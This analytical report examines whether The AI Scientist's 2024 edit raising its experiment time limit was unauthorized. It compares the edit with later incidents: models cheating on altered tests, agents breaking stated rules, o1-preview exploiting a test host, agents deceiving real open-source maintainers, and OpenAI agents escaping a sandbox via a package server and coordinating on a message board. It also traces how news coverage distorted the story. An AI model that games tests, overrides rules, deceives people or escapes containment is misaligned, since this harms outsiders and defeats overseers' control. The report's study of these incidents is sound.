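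It is harder to say whether the system could have inferred the limit's purpose. Programmers use timeouts both to catch programs that have hung and to ration shared machines. Raising a limit meant to catch hung programs is a sensible fix when the program is merely slow, but raising one meant to ration a machine takes more than a fair share. The message that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds is consistent with either purpose. An engineer who knew that the project had hundreds of ideas to get through on eight chips would suspect rationing, but there is no sign that the model knew this. The model could perhaps have guessed, and a cautious agent would have treated the limit as deliberate until it learned otherwise. The purpose test therefore weakly favors calling the edit unauthorized.

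*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of misconduct by coding agents, uses a version of the purpose test that doesn't depend on any particular limit. A language model reads the log of a finished task and decides whether the agent used resources "beyond reasonable bounds for the given task". The benchmark's examples include starting too many processes and filling up disk space, which almost exactly describe the self-relaunch and the checkpoint run. The timeout edit is less clear, because four hours is not an excessive time to train a neural network. Under this test, the two edits that bypassed no known limit would probably count as violations, and the edit that raised a limit might not.

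The table shows how the tests apply to these three edits and to the deletion of the tool-use markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a change the researchers had forbidden.

| Change | Broke a stated prohibition? | Went beyond the permission? | Defeated a purpose the system could infer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout edit | None known | No, judging by the file; probably, judging by what the makers thought they had delegated | Probably |
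| Self-relaunch | None known | No, judging by the file | Yes, since endless copies could not help the experiment |
| Checkpoint run | None known | No, judging by the file | Probably, since disks are finite |
| Deleted markers | Yes | Yes, because the instruction excluded the markers | Partly, because the researchers had hidden the code that checked for them |

Anyone who calls the timeout edit unauthorized is therefore relying on the makers' understanding or on the purpose test, and should say so. Describing the edit as "against the makers' wishes" is easier to defend.

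### Instrumental convergence and the junior engineer

Lu and colleagues assumed something like the purpose test when they described the edit as bypassing their constraints, because that description makes sense only if an unstated limit can bind the system. Dharna and colleagues made the assumption explicit in 2026, when they wrote of models that exploit an "unarticulated constraint". They held the people who set the task partly responsible, since machine-learning methods often "give you what you asked for but not what you wanted".

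In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further and read the episode as a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. An agent that writes papers, one that plays chess and one that runs a shop would all do better with more time and computing power. A capable agent might therefore seek these things without anyone asking it to, and might remove limits that stand in the way. Mowshowitz's examples were more computing power, more storage and more copies of the system, all for the sake of a science paper. Mowshowitz called the episode a "harmless toy example" and welcomed it because it gave an early look, with little harm, at a problem that could become serious.

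Much of that list does not hold up, since the copies were of the experiment script and the full disk looks like carelessness. The time limit fits better, because more time was a means to finishing the experiment. But instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals, so one system with one goal provides little evidence for it. The theory is also mostly about resources that help with nearly anything, and two extra hours for one training run would have helped only with that run. The system would have been a much better example if it had saved up computing time for experiments it had not yet planned.

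Anders Sandberg, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, had a different doubt. He thought much depended on how well the system understood what it was trying to do. Explaining an agent's behavior by instrumental convergence assumes the agent recognized that a resource would be useful. If the model only changed a number to make an error go away, as Koppel thought, it may not have recognized this.

A defender of Mowshowitz could reply that the danger doesn't depend on whether the system understands what it is doing, because a system that removes limits by reflex could do so in any task that a limit interrupts. This is a good argument for taking the edit seriously, but not for calling it instrumental convergence. A reflex to clear errors would lead a system to remove only the limits that produce error messages, even where removing others would gain it far more resources.

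One participant compared the model to a junior engineer who mistakenly thinks the job is to get a green checkmark from the test. The participant doubted that this kind of mistake was a clear case of instrumental convergence but still called the result "misaligned behavior".

The comparison with an engineer who raises the timeout on a test works better for the motive than for the harm. The engineer's change may stop the test from showing what it was meant to show, such as whether the code is fast enough. A four-hour experiment gives a result at least as informative as a two-hour one, but uses more chip time. However, a colleague will often review an engineer's change before it takes effect, while the harness in The AI Scientist ran whatever the model wrote.

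A misunderstanding would not make the result acceptable, but that doesn't show that the edit was unauthorized. Under the prohibition test, a misunderstanding is irrelevant because there was no known rule to misunderstand. Under the purpose test, it is no excuse if a competent agent would have seen what the limit was for. It would excuse the edit only under a test based on what the system meant to do.

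### What intent would add

Whether an edit was a mistake or defiance depends on the system's intent, which matters for predicting what the system will do next. A system that misread the limit should stop raising it once someone explains it, but one that was trying to get rid of the limit might look for another way to avoid it.

Judging intent takes much more evidence than judging an action. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case on deception and on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and it found elements of both in 25 cases. METR could work from its own evaluations for 18 cases. It warns that many of the public reports behind the others contain very little information, which makes those cases harder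 to grade.

The timeout edit would be a hard case for a resolver who had to establish intent. The few published lines of the model's reply show that it knew it was raising a limit, but not that it knew anyone would object. The resolver would be guessing, and two resolvers could reach opposite answers from the same screenshot.

Resolution criteria should therefore rest mostly on facts that logs, files or testimony can settle. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a rogue deployment this way, as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". A resolver can often find out what people knew and allowed, even when the agent's reasons are unclear. The definition would also exclude the self-relaunch without debate about motive, because the extra processes were not agents.

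### Experiments with a stated rule

In later experiments, researchers told models the rule and recorded whether they followed it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description of what the code should do. A model that followed the description would fail the tests, so any pass meant the model had cheated. When they compared prompt wordings, every version included the sentence "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS".

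On the altered tasks from SWE-bench, where a model has to work across several files, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. Zhong and colleagues measured these rates after revising the prompts to discourage cheating. Some models edited the tests. Others followed the rule literally but wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer it expected. The purpose test would catch this second kind of cheating, but the prohibition test would miss it.

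The prompt's wording mattered most on shorter, single-file tasks. Under the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. Under the strictest, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. Every prompt had the same ban on editing tests, so the difference came from the rest of the instructions. The strictest prompt told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not tailor the code to pass.

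In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) varied where the agent found the rule. They built 97 workplace scenarios, set in seven invented organizations, in which the agent could fully complete its assignment only by breaking a rule, for example by sending a payment that still lacked a signature. In one version, the user stated the rule in the assignment, and in another, the assignment pointed to an internal document that contained it. They ran each scenario with and without persistence, meaning instructions to keep going until the work was done and reminders whenever the agent stopped early.

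| Where the agent found the rule | Broke the rule, without persistence | Broke the rule, with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These are averages over 12 models. With persistence, the violation rate for rules in documents ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Ignorance of the rule explains few of these violations, since in 98.3% of them the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used one of the organization's work tools. Lee and colleagues also had a language model examine a sample of 98 such violations, and in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents most often justified breaking the rule by citing the user's goal.

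The time limit in The AI Scientist was more like a rule in a document than a rule in the instructions. The model came across it in its surroundings, while a harness kept sending it back to finish the job. If many models in 2026 read written rules in a similar position and overrode them, it is not very surprising that a 2024 model overrode a time limit with no known explanation. The 2024 model may not have needed any special drive to get around limits.

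The experiments also weaken the defense that the system would have followed the rule if told about it. A sentence in the prompt would probably have prevented many of the edits, but perhaps not all. The rates don't carry over to 2024, because the models and tasks were different. But the experiments do provide much better examples of an AI system knowingly breaking a rule than the timeout edit, since no one has produced a rule that the edit broke.

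The comparison makes the 2024 system look worse in one respect. In the experiments, an agent had to break the rule or leave the task unfinished. *ScopeBench* was built the same way, and eight models stayed within the stated limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Caldwell and colleagues warn that violations should be less common when there is a permitted way to reach the goal. The AI Scientist had one, since it could have made its experiment smaller, though that might have made the comparison with the baseline unfair.

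The AI Scientist ran without a person in the loop, so it had no one to ask before editing its time limit. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

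## Where it happened: sandbox, test or ordinary use

Even if the timeout edit broke no rule, it would matter more if it could have affected anything outside the developers' own project. It is unclear what would have prevented that, because the developers have given two descriptions of how the system was contained that are hard to reconcile.

### Whether there was a sandbox

The 2024 accounts suggest that the system ran with little or no sandboxing. Lu and colleagues acknowledged "minimal direct sandboxing in the code" and recommended stricter isolation, such as a container, which is a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and processes. Sakana AI also suggested sandboxing as a remedy. Both recommendations would be odd if a strict sandbox had already been in place.

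Two years later, the makers told Dharna and colleagues that they had let the system run its code "within a controlled sandbox" and that the edits had happened despite this. Dharna and colleagues gave much the same description in their own summary. But the forum commenter who compared the released code with the screenshots wrote that there was no sandbox.

The makers' two accounts, read literally, could both be true. The phrase "in the code" does not rule out a sandbox around the program, such as a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). The commenter would not have seen such a sandbox, because it would not appear in the released code.

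The runs that went wrong show how strict any sandbox could have been. Processes multiplied until a person stepped in, so no cap on processes stopped them in time. One run used nearly a terabyte of storage, so any storage cap was at least that high. The system also needed some internet access to search Semantic Scholar and to use models hosted by other companies, such as Claude and GPT-4o. The experiment script may have had less access than the harness, but the advice to restrict internet access suggests that the makers had not restricted it much.

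Where the accounts conflict, the one from 2024 deserves more weight. The makers wrote it soon after the runs, included supporting details, and were admitting a weakness in their own work. The later account is a short recollection for a collection of stories about AI systems that get round constraints, and a sandbox makes the story better. The makers also kept the older wording in the preprint edition of their *Nature* article, which appeared in the same year as the collection. The safest description is that the system had minimal sandboxing, which may have included some weak isolation.

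Part of the disagreement may be about what "sandbox" means. Dharna and colleagues describe a sandbox "with hardcoded time limits" and write that the system sometimes targeted the "evaluation sandbox" itself. If the time limit was part of the sandbox, then raising it was an attack on the sandbox. This usage is reasonable, since Lu and colleagues also listed a cap on storage under strict sandboxing. But a time limit restricts a program's resources and does not isolate it from anything. Raising the limit allowed an experiment to run longer without giving it access to any more files or a different network.

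Neither account supports the claim that the system escaped a sandbox. Either there was no sandbox to escape, or the model edited a file inside one and the harness ran the edited file there.

### What "in the lab" can mean

People often say that an AI system did something "in the lab", usually to reassure someone. They could mean that a barrier contained the system, that the run was an evaluation, or that the effects were not real. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

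Containment depends on which routes out of a system are open, and the people in charge may not know all of them. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, without the component such a circuit usually needs. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver, whose output came from signals it picked up from nearby computers. Nobody had considered that signals could enter by radio.

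Nobody reported that The AI Scientist affected anything outside the project, but nobody reported a barrier that stopped it from doing so either. Code with minimal sandboxing can often do whatever the person who started it could do, which may include deleting unrelated files or sending data elsewhere. The lack of reported harm outside the project is therefore evidence about what the system's code tried to do, but very little evidence about how well its makers had contained it.

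There is a fair case for calling the runs an evaluation, since running a system mainly to see how well it does is close to testing it. Lu and colleagues compared four language models by the papers each finished and the scores those papers got, and they wrote that they were sharing the work "primarily to show what is currently possible".

However, the system ran into the time limit while doing real research on small networks. Its makers were not testing whether it would respect a limit, and nobody had set the limit up as an obstacle. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 stories partly on this basis, concentrating on surprises that came up while researchers were pursuing something else and mostly leaving out staged tests of whether a model would manipulate or coerce people. "Ordinary research use" is the better description, as long as it is clear that the system was a prototype and its users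 were the people who built it. If the widely seen screenshot comes from an earlier version of the code, as seems likely, the run was probably part of building the system, which is even less like a formal evaluation.

The difference matters because systems can behave differently under test. Dharna and colleagues recount another experiment, in which researchers studying simulated evolution tested each mutated program in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying during it. Nothing in the published prompt would have suggested to The AI Scientist's model that anyone was testing its conduct, so its edits are fairly direct evidence of how that system behaved at work. But they come from one prototype using 2024 models and are weak evidence about later systems.

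Effects are simulated when the people, money or files involved are invented. Dharna and colleagues mention a model that was told to act as a stock trader, traded on inside information and then tried to cover it up. The company was made up, so no real investor lost anything. The AI Scientist's effects were real, because the chips, processes and disk involved were real.

The effects were also small. Even if the timeout edit worked, it would have added only two hours on one chip, about 2% of the computing time that a batch of ideas took. The self-relaunch and the checkpoint run probably cost the developers more.

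### OpenAI's o1-preview, 2024

A month after Sakana AI's post, OpenAI described a similar-looking event in its system card for the o1-preview model, a document covering the model's abilities and risks. The model was taking a capture-the-flag test, a hacking exercise in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a target computer. A bug had kept the target from starting. While looking for the target on the test network, the model found that a misconfiguration had left open a control interface for the machine hosting the exercise. It briefly tried to repair the target, then used the interface to start a new copy with an instruction to print the flag.

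Everything the model accessed was part of OpenAI's test setup, and OpenAI reported no harm. It called the behavior benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected from its models. But OpenAI also saw signs of instrumental convergence and power seeking, because when the model's goal proved impossible, the model gained more access and used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

The o1-preview case is the closest of the comparison cases to the timeout edit. Both models met an obstacle that looked like a technical fault and got past it with something within reach. The o1-preview case goes further in two ways. The model used the controls of the machine running the exercise, while The AI Scientist's model changed a file it had been asked to edit. The shortcut also spoiled the test, since getting the flag no longer showed any skill at breaking into the target, whereas The AI Scientist's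 experiment would still have been valid if it had run for four hours.

o1-preview was in an evaluation, where testers want to find out what a model will do when it gets stuck, while the timeout edit came up in work that the makers wanted done for its own sake. The o1-preview case might rank higher on severity and the timeout edit higher on what it shows about behavior in ordinary use.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test, July 2026

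The most troubling conduct toward individual people came from a test in which the sandbox worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organizations.

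| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

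A maintainer refused the code. Another person suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI wrote in August that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", though some actions had a limited effect. By October, its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stated more firmly that no real-world harm was caused. That is true only if harm excludes the time and trust of the people the agent tried to deceive. GitHub confirmed that some of the conduct violated its terms of service and worked with UK AISI to remove what the agent had left behind.

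Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of UK AISI's computers, and no agent tried to break out of them. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI stressed that this was not an escape, since the agents acted through the internet access they had been given, though it had not expected trouble there.

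UK AISI said it had not told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. Some of the agents' conduct might therefore not count as unauthorized under the strictest test, which requires a stated prohibition. That is a good reason to doubt the test, because an agent can work out without a written rule that it should not invent people to mislead a stranger. It would be much harder to work out from a timeout message that allowing four hours was forbidden.

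The agents faced some of the same pressures as The AI Scientist. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. UK AISI did not think this fully explained the agents' behaviour, since in other runs they acted the same way even when they had the instructions they needed.

It is less clear what the agent thought it was doing. In August, UK AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulated copies of the test. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.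 The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

In those reruns the behavior was much the same as in July, but the model was not interacting with a real person. The researchers' setup determined whether the effects were real, and the model's choices corresponded poorly to that difference. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advised evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation.

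Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted the runs in the same way as UK AISI, with nine of Mythos 5's 43 going beyond the intended scope, so the model's developer and its tester agree on the scale. Nobody has given such a count for the timeout edit.

### Anthropic's tests with a mistaken internet connection

UK AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet. Anthropic reported in 2026 that in four other incidents, all in cybersecurity evaluations that a single partner had built for it, the testers did not know about the connection. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the model access to the open internet. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have.

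To look for other incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of the models' work for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no other cases of similar or worse severity.

Claude's testers had told it that everything was simulated, so it had a better excuse than Mythos 5 had in UK AISI's test. That matters for judging intent, but anything Claude did to a public address still affected somebody's real system, even if Claude treated the address as part of the exercise. Anyone classifying the event has to record the actual setting and the setting described to the model as separate facts.

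A smaller mismatch of this kind occurred in 2024, when The AI Scientist's model had incomplete rather than false information about its surroundings. Nobody was deliberately testing how the model would respond to wrong information in either case.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

The fourth case is a full escape from a sandbox into other people's systems. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in a sandbox cut off from both the internet and OpenAI's infrastructure, with some safeguards disabled. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got around the controls and broke into the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets.

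The agents got out through Artifactory, a server that stores software packages for other programs to install. OpenAI traced the trouble back to May, when agents began using the server to leave messages for one another. In early July agents compromised it and caused an outage. Agents then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They also used other organizations' publicly exposed login credentials. Most of the activity came from the unreleased model.

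This case was far larger than any other here. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. It reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and that around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, trying to cheat on the test by getting its answers.

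An internal team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using the message board in late May. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and failed to act on others. The AI Scientist's edits were easier for its makers to notice, more because the model made them openly than because of any special monitoring.

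The harm is also of a different order. Breaking into a company's systems is harmful whatever the intruder does there, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI called the actions unintended and a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the exercises. The timeout edit could be described in much the same way, as a byproduct of trying to finish an experiment, but a similar motive does not make the two events similar in kind.

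OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as part of its explanation. The AI Scientist's repair loop had a similar problem on a small scale, since the model had no way to report that the experiment needed more time.

### The five cases side by side

The table answers the three questions about setting for each case.

| Case | Did a barrier contain the system? | Was it an evaluation? | Were the effects real, and on whom? |
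|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, 2024 | Minimal sandboxing; no reported effect outside the project | No, ordinary research with a prototype | Yes, on its makers' computing time, processes and storage |
| o1-preview, 2024 | Partly; the model got past its target to the machine hosting the test | Yes | Yes, but only on OpenAI's own test setup |
| UK AISI's test, 2026 | Yes toward UK AISI's other systems; no toward the internet, by choice | Yes | Yes, on a real software project, its maintainer and other people |
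| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | No, because of a mistaken internet connection | Yes | The model could reach real systems, though its testers had told it otherwise |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | No; agents broke out of the sandbox | Yes | Yes, on OpenAI's infrastructure, Hugging Face and the owners of exposed credentials |

The AI Scientist case is the only one of the five that did not happen in an evaluation, and its effects stayed inside the project. The two cases with the clearest effects on outsiders were both tests. In these cases, the pattern is nearly the opposite of what the common defense that something was "only a test" implies.

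That is partly a result of how people test hacking skills. UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all turned off protections that ordinary users' models have, to find out the most a model could do. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. The testers also set tasks that call for breaking into things, so a model that goes too far is likely to do it by breaking into something else. They also needed to give their agents some access to software, and in two cases the agents used that access to reach the outside.

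Five cases cannot show that tests are more dangerous than ordinary use. They appear here because organizations noticed them and published reports, and testers keep better records than most users do. A company whose agent raised a limit during routine work may never have noticed or reported it.

A tightly controlled test can also affect outsiders. In 2023, testers examined whether GPT-4 could get past one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the model worked in a tightly constrained sandbox and could not browse the web. A researcher carried out its actions, and the testers had suggested hiring a worker through TaskRabbit, an online service for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model deceived a real person without leaving the sandbox, through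 a channel that the testers had opened and operated themselves.

Ordinary research can put other people's equipment at risk. Dharna and colleagues also collected a story from a Google DeepMind project to control the superheated gas in a real fusion reactor at a Swiss university. The AI controller kept the gas stable by using magnetic coils that had a different purpose. The physicists were amazed that it worked but asked the team not to do it again, because the strain might eventually have broken the machine. The researchers then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. Nobody had been testing whether the controller would misuse equipment.

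The fusion controller and The AI Scientist were both doing the work they had been given, and neither is known to have broken a stated rule. In both cases, people saw afterwards that they should have set a limit or protected an existing one. The two systems differ mainly in what they could damage. The AI Scientist reportedly affected only computers that its makers were using for the project.

How far those effects spread depended on who else was using the computers. On a university cluster, the self-relaunch could have slowed or crashed other people's work, and the disk-filling run could have left them no space to save it. The makers mentioned no other users, and if there were none, a longer time limit took computing time only from the makers' own experiments.

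## Tracing what the coverage added

Most people who know about the timeout edit learned of it from news stories and blog posts. By 2025 some of these described an AI that had tried to escape human control, though neither of the makers' accounts from August 2024 mentions an escape. Writers added the idea in small steps, most of which are still visible in the texts.

### Five elements to check

Readers can compare any of these stories with the record by asking who edited what, whether the story describes an attempt or a completed edit, why the edit happened, and where.

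| Element | What the record supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A language model, editing files through Aider | Which model |
| What | A time limit in the experiment script | Who wrote the timer, though probably the makers |
| Attempted or done | The model raised the limit in the file | Whether any experiment ran longer as a result |
| Why | To get past a timeout error | Whether the model considered what the limit was for |
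| Where | On computers the makers used for the project, during ordinary research | Whether the system had any isolation beyond "minimal" sandboxing |

Separating the elements of the coverage helps, because a story can use an accurate verb and still invent a motive. Most stories about escape kept the makers' cautious "attempted", while some much more accurate stories dropped it.

### The first reports, August 2024

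Sakana AI introduced the first loose wording when it called the experiment script the system's "own code" in the "Bloopers" part of its post. Writers who repeated the phrase were at least quoting the company correctly. The company also wrote "tried" and included the screenshots, which let careful readers check the wording.

On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *Sakana AI creates an ‘AI Scientist’ to automate scientific research and discovery* (2024) led with the automation of research, not the edit. It called The AI Scientist, which is a program that uses language models made by other companies, a "generative AI model". This small error blurs the line between the model and the script it edited.

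A day later, on 14 August, Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* (2024) put the edit in the headline. It quoted the opening of a report by the technology site Ars Technica, in which the system "began unexpectedly modifying its own code". But NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a notice from a standards body for publishers and libraries, quoted the same opening as "began unexpectedly attempting to modify its own experiment code".

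NISO's version is better on two of the five elements. "Attempting" leaves open whether the change had any effect, and "experiment" identifies the file. The simplest explanation for the difference is that Ars Technica revised the sentence after Slashdot had copied it. NISO's notice mentions something Koppel wrote in the last week of August, so it is probably later than Slashdot's copy. A copying mistake is less likely, because few people add a correct technical detail by accident. The two quotations don't prove a revision, but if there was one, the looser wording was published first.

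Both versions continue with the phrase "to extend the time it had to work on a problem". This makes the limit sound like the time limit on an exam, but it applied to each run of an experiment. One Slashdot reader wrote that the model "knew it was being tested and cheated to get more time", and another replied that the model didn't know anything.

Other Slashdot readers joked about Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity. One called the story clickbait, arguing that a longer limit is the obvious fix for a timeout and that nobody had told the model what it could not edit. Koppel gave a similar explanation later in the month. The reader also wrongly claimed that the makers had never called the behavior unexpected; Sakana AI used that word in its post.

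On 15 August, Fudzilla's *AI code writer extends its run time* (2024) misreported the edit, saying the system was "dragging projects out" and writing code "so that it takes longer to run". The model was trying to give slow code more time, not to slow it down. Fudzilla also quoted the makers correctly but credited them with a warning that came mostly from a journalist. Ars Technica had warned that an AI running code unsupervised could accidentally break critical infrastructure or create malware, and Fudzilla wrote that "the researchers emphasise" this. The makers had raised the possibility of computer viruses elsewhere in their post, but they had not mentioned infrastructure.

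Writers who worked from the research paper changed its account less. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 383*, a newsletter about AI research, quoted the paper on the time limit under the label "Weird safety stuff" and did not mention self-modification or escape. Earlier in the same item, Clark quoted the makers as saying that they returned errors to Aider "upon a failure or time-out". Together, the two quotations contain most of Koppel's explanation.

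*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* also quoted the paper at length, but Mowshowitz's summary was looser. Where the paper described the system importing unfamiliar software libraries, Mowshowitz described it as "downloading" them, though a Python program can normally import only what is already installed. Mowshowitz also described the AI as "deliberately editing the code to remove" its limits, but in the one published example it doubled the limit.

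### Several runs become one

Some writers joined the separate runs into a single story. On 21 August the German technology blog Basic Thinking (2024) reported that The AI Scientist had got round its time limit by restarting itself, which gave it "fresh" running time. It thus presented the self-relaunch as the method of the timeout edit. The makers described two runs, and the model's stated reason for the relaunch was to start the next experiment. The combined story sounds reasonable because, if the timer was in the script, each new copy would probably have started its own clock.

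The futurist Mark van Rijmenam went further in an undated post, *When AI Starts Hacking Itself*. He wrote that the attempt to extend the running time led to "uncontrolled loops and massive data consumption", which presents the self-relaunch and the checkpoint run as consequences of the timeout edit. The post ends by sending readers to Ars Technica for the full article, so a reader could easily think Ars Technica had reported this combined story.

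Writers also changed the description of where the event happened. Ars Technica had written of a "controlled research environment", a vague phrase that could refer to the makers' supervision. Basic Thinking called the environment safe and isolated, then reported that the makers recommended isolation. *Intelligenza artificiale modifica il suo codice*, from the Italian news site Il Sussidiario, said the company had explained that sandboxing was already in place. The 2024 accounts contradict both articles. The makers did later describe a controlled sandbox, but that recollection appeared in 2026, too late for either article to have used it. Il Sussidiario did better than most in telling readers that the screenshots showed code for the experiment file.

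The alarmed version of the story appeared in less than three weeks. On 1 September, Metro World News' *Skynet?* (2024) reported that an AI had "managed to modify its own code" to get round its creators' restrictions. It treated the loop and the time limit as separate events, which Basic Thinking did not, and credited its information to National Geographic. But it said both happened during "a series of security tests", and the makers described no such tests. If it were right, the edit would have been an evaluation result, and a resolver might have to exclude it from a question about ordinary use.

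Later that month, soon after OpenAI released o1-preview, the blogger Scott Alexander summarized the story then circulating in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the system supposedly "went rogue" when it "couldn't write a good paper within the allotted time" and "hacked itself to remove the limit". This version had turned the time limit on one experiment into a deadline for the whole paper.

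Alexander sided with Koppel against this version, but conceded that it was "not literally false" to say an AI scientist had edited its own code to remove its limitations. He objected that the sentence leads people to imagine something far more exciting than a coding program clearing an error. That is a good point about headlines in general, but the concession was slightly too generous, since the published edit raised one limit and did not remove it. Alexander also wrote that the programmers "made no effort" to stop the system from modifying its own code, which doesn't fit the released program, where the model seems unable to edit the harness.

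### The second wave, 2025 and after

By April 2025 the story was circulating again, with little new information. The Daily Galaxy's *This Was Bound to Happen* asked whether the edit pointed toward an "Out-of-Control Intelligence". Its account stayed fairly close to the first reports, describing an attempt to extend the running time and saying the action was "not directly harmful". But it called the file the "startup script", which sounds like the program that launches the AI, and said the AI acted "quietly", although the model had explained the change in its reply. When a reader shared the article on a discussion site, the byline there credited Ars Technica first and The Daily Galaxy only in brackets.

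The earliest escape story with a firm date is from 19 May 2025. *This moment was inevitable* (Rubila, 2025), written for the Farmingdale Observer and later copied out by a blogger, describes an AI "attempting to rewrite its code to escape human control". The article dates the unveiling of The AI Scientist to late 2023, but Sakana AI announced it in August 2024. The company was founded in 2023, which may explain the mistake.

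Rubila took the title from a remark attributed to a "Dr. Hiroshi Yamada, lead researcher at Sakana AI". The 2024 paper has no author of that name, and the remark is not in the company's post. (Yutaro Yamada was the first author of the paper on the AI Scientist's second version, which might explain the surname.) *This Moment Was Inevitable* (2025), which appeared on 21 July on a site that filed it under "lifestyle", gives the same opening words to an unnamed lead researcher but continues differently. Rubila's second sentence is about "the fundamental question of control retention", while the July version's is about AI systems that "naturally develop capabilities". A genuine quotation can lose its speaker's name as people repeat it, but its second sentence should not change. Neither version is reliable evidence of what the makers thought.

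The two articles also credit the company with safety measures that its documents do not mention. Sakana AI had recommended sandboxing, and the paper also recommended limits on internet access and storage. Rubila reported that layers of code verification, continuous monitoring and strict authentication were already in place. *This Moment Was Inevitable* credited the company with independent security audits and "redundant kill-switch mechanisms". Sakana AI had published the edit as a blooper, but a reader of these articles could reasonably infer that the company had treated it as a serious breach.

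Talk Android's *AI stuns researchers by rewriting its own code to overcome limitations* is undated, but the site lists it beside posts from 2025. It describes the purpose of the edit roughly correctly, as getting more time for experiments. But it changes the edited file to the system's "own underlying code" and the setting to a "secure testing environment". The first risk it lists is disruption to critical infrastructure. Ars Technica had given the same general warning in 2024, but Talk Android links it to "unauthorized system modifications".

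Three other pages have no date, so their place in the sequence is uncertain. Inspenet's *Shocking! AI in Japan reprograms itself to evade human control* credits the Spanish newspaper La Razón. It closely resembles the Metro World News article, and both describe the system as a tool for creating and revising texts, which suggests a common source in Spanish. If Inspenet also published in 2024, the wording about evading control appeared before Rubila's article.

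El Cronista, an Argentine business daily, covered the story in its Spanish edition with a headline about the arrival of Terminator and an AI that had escaped its programmers' control. It reported that the company had carried out an exhaustive investigation, and that the first findings pointed to the AI's capacity for "self-learning". The makers had published the model's explanation with the first announcement, and neither of their accounts mentions an investigation. The system's language models did not learn from the runs.

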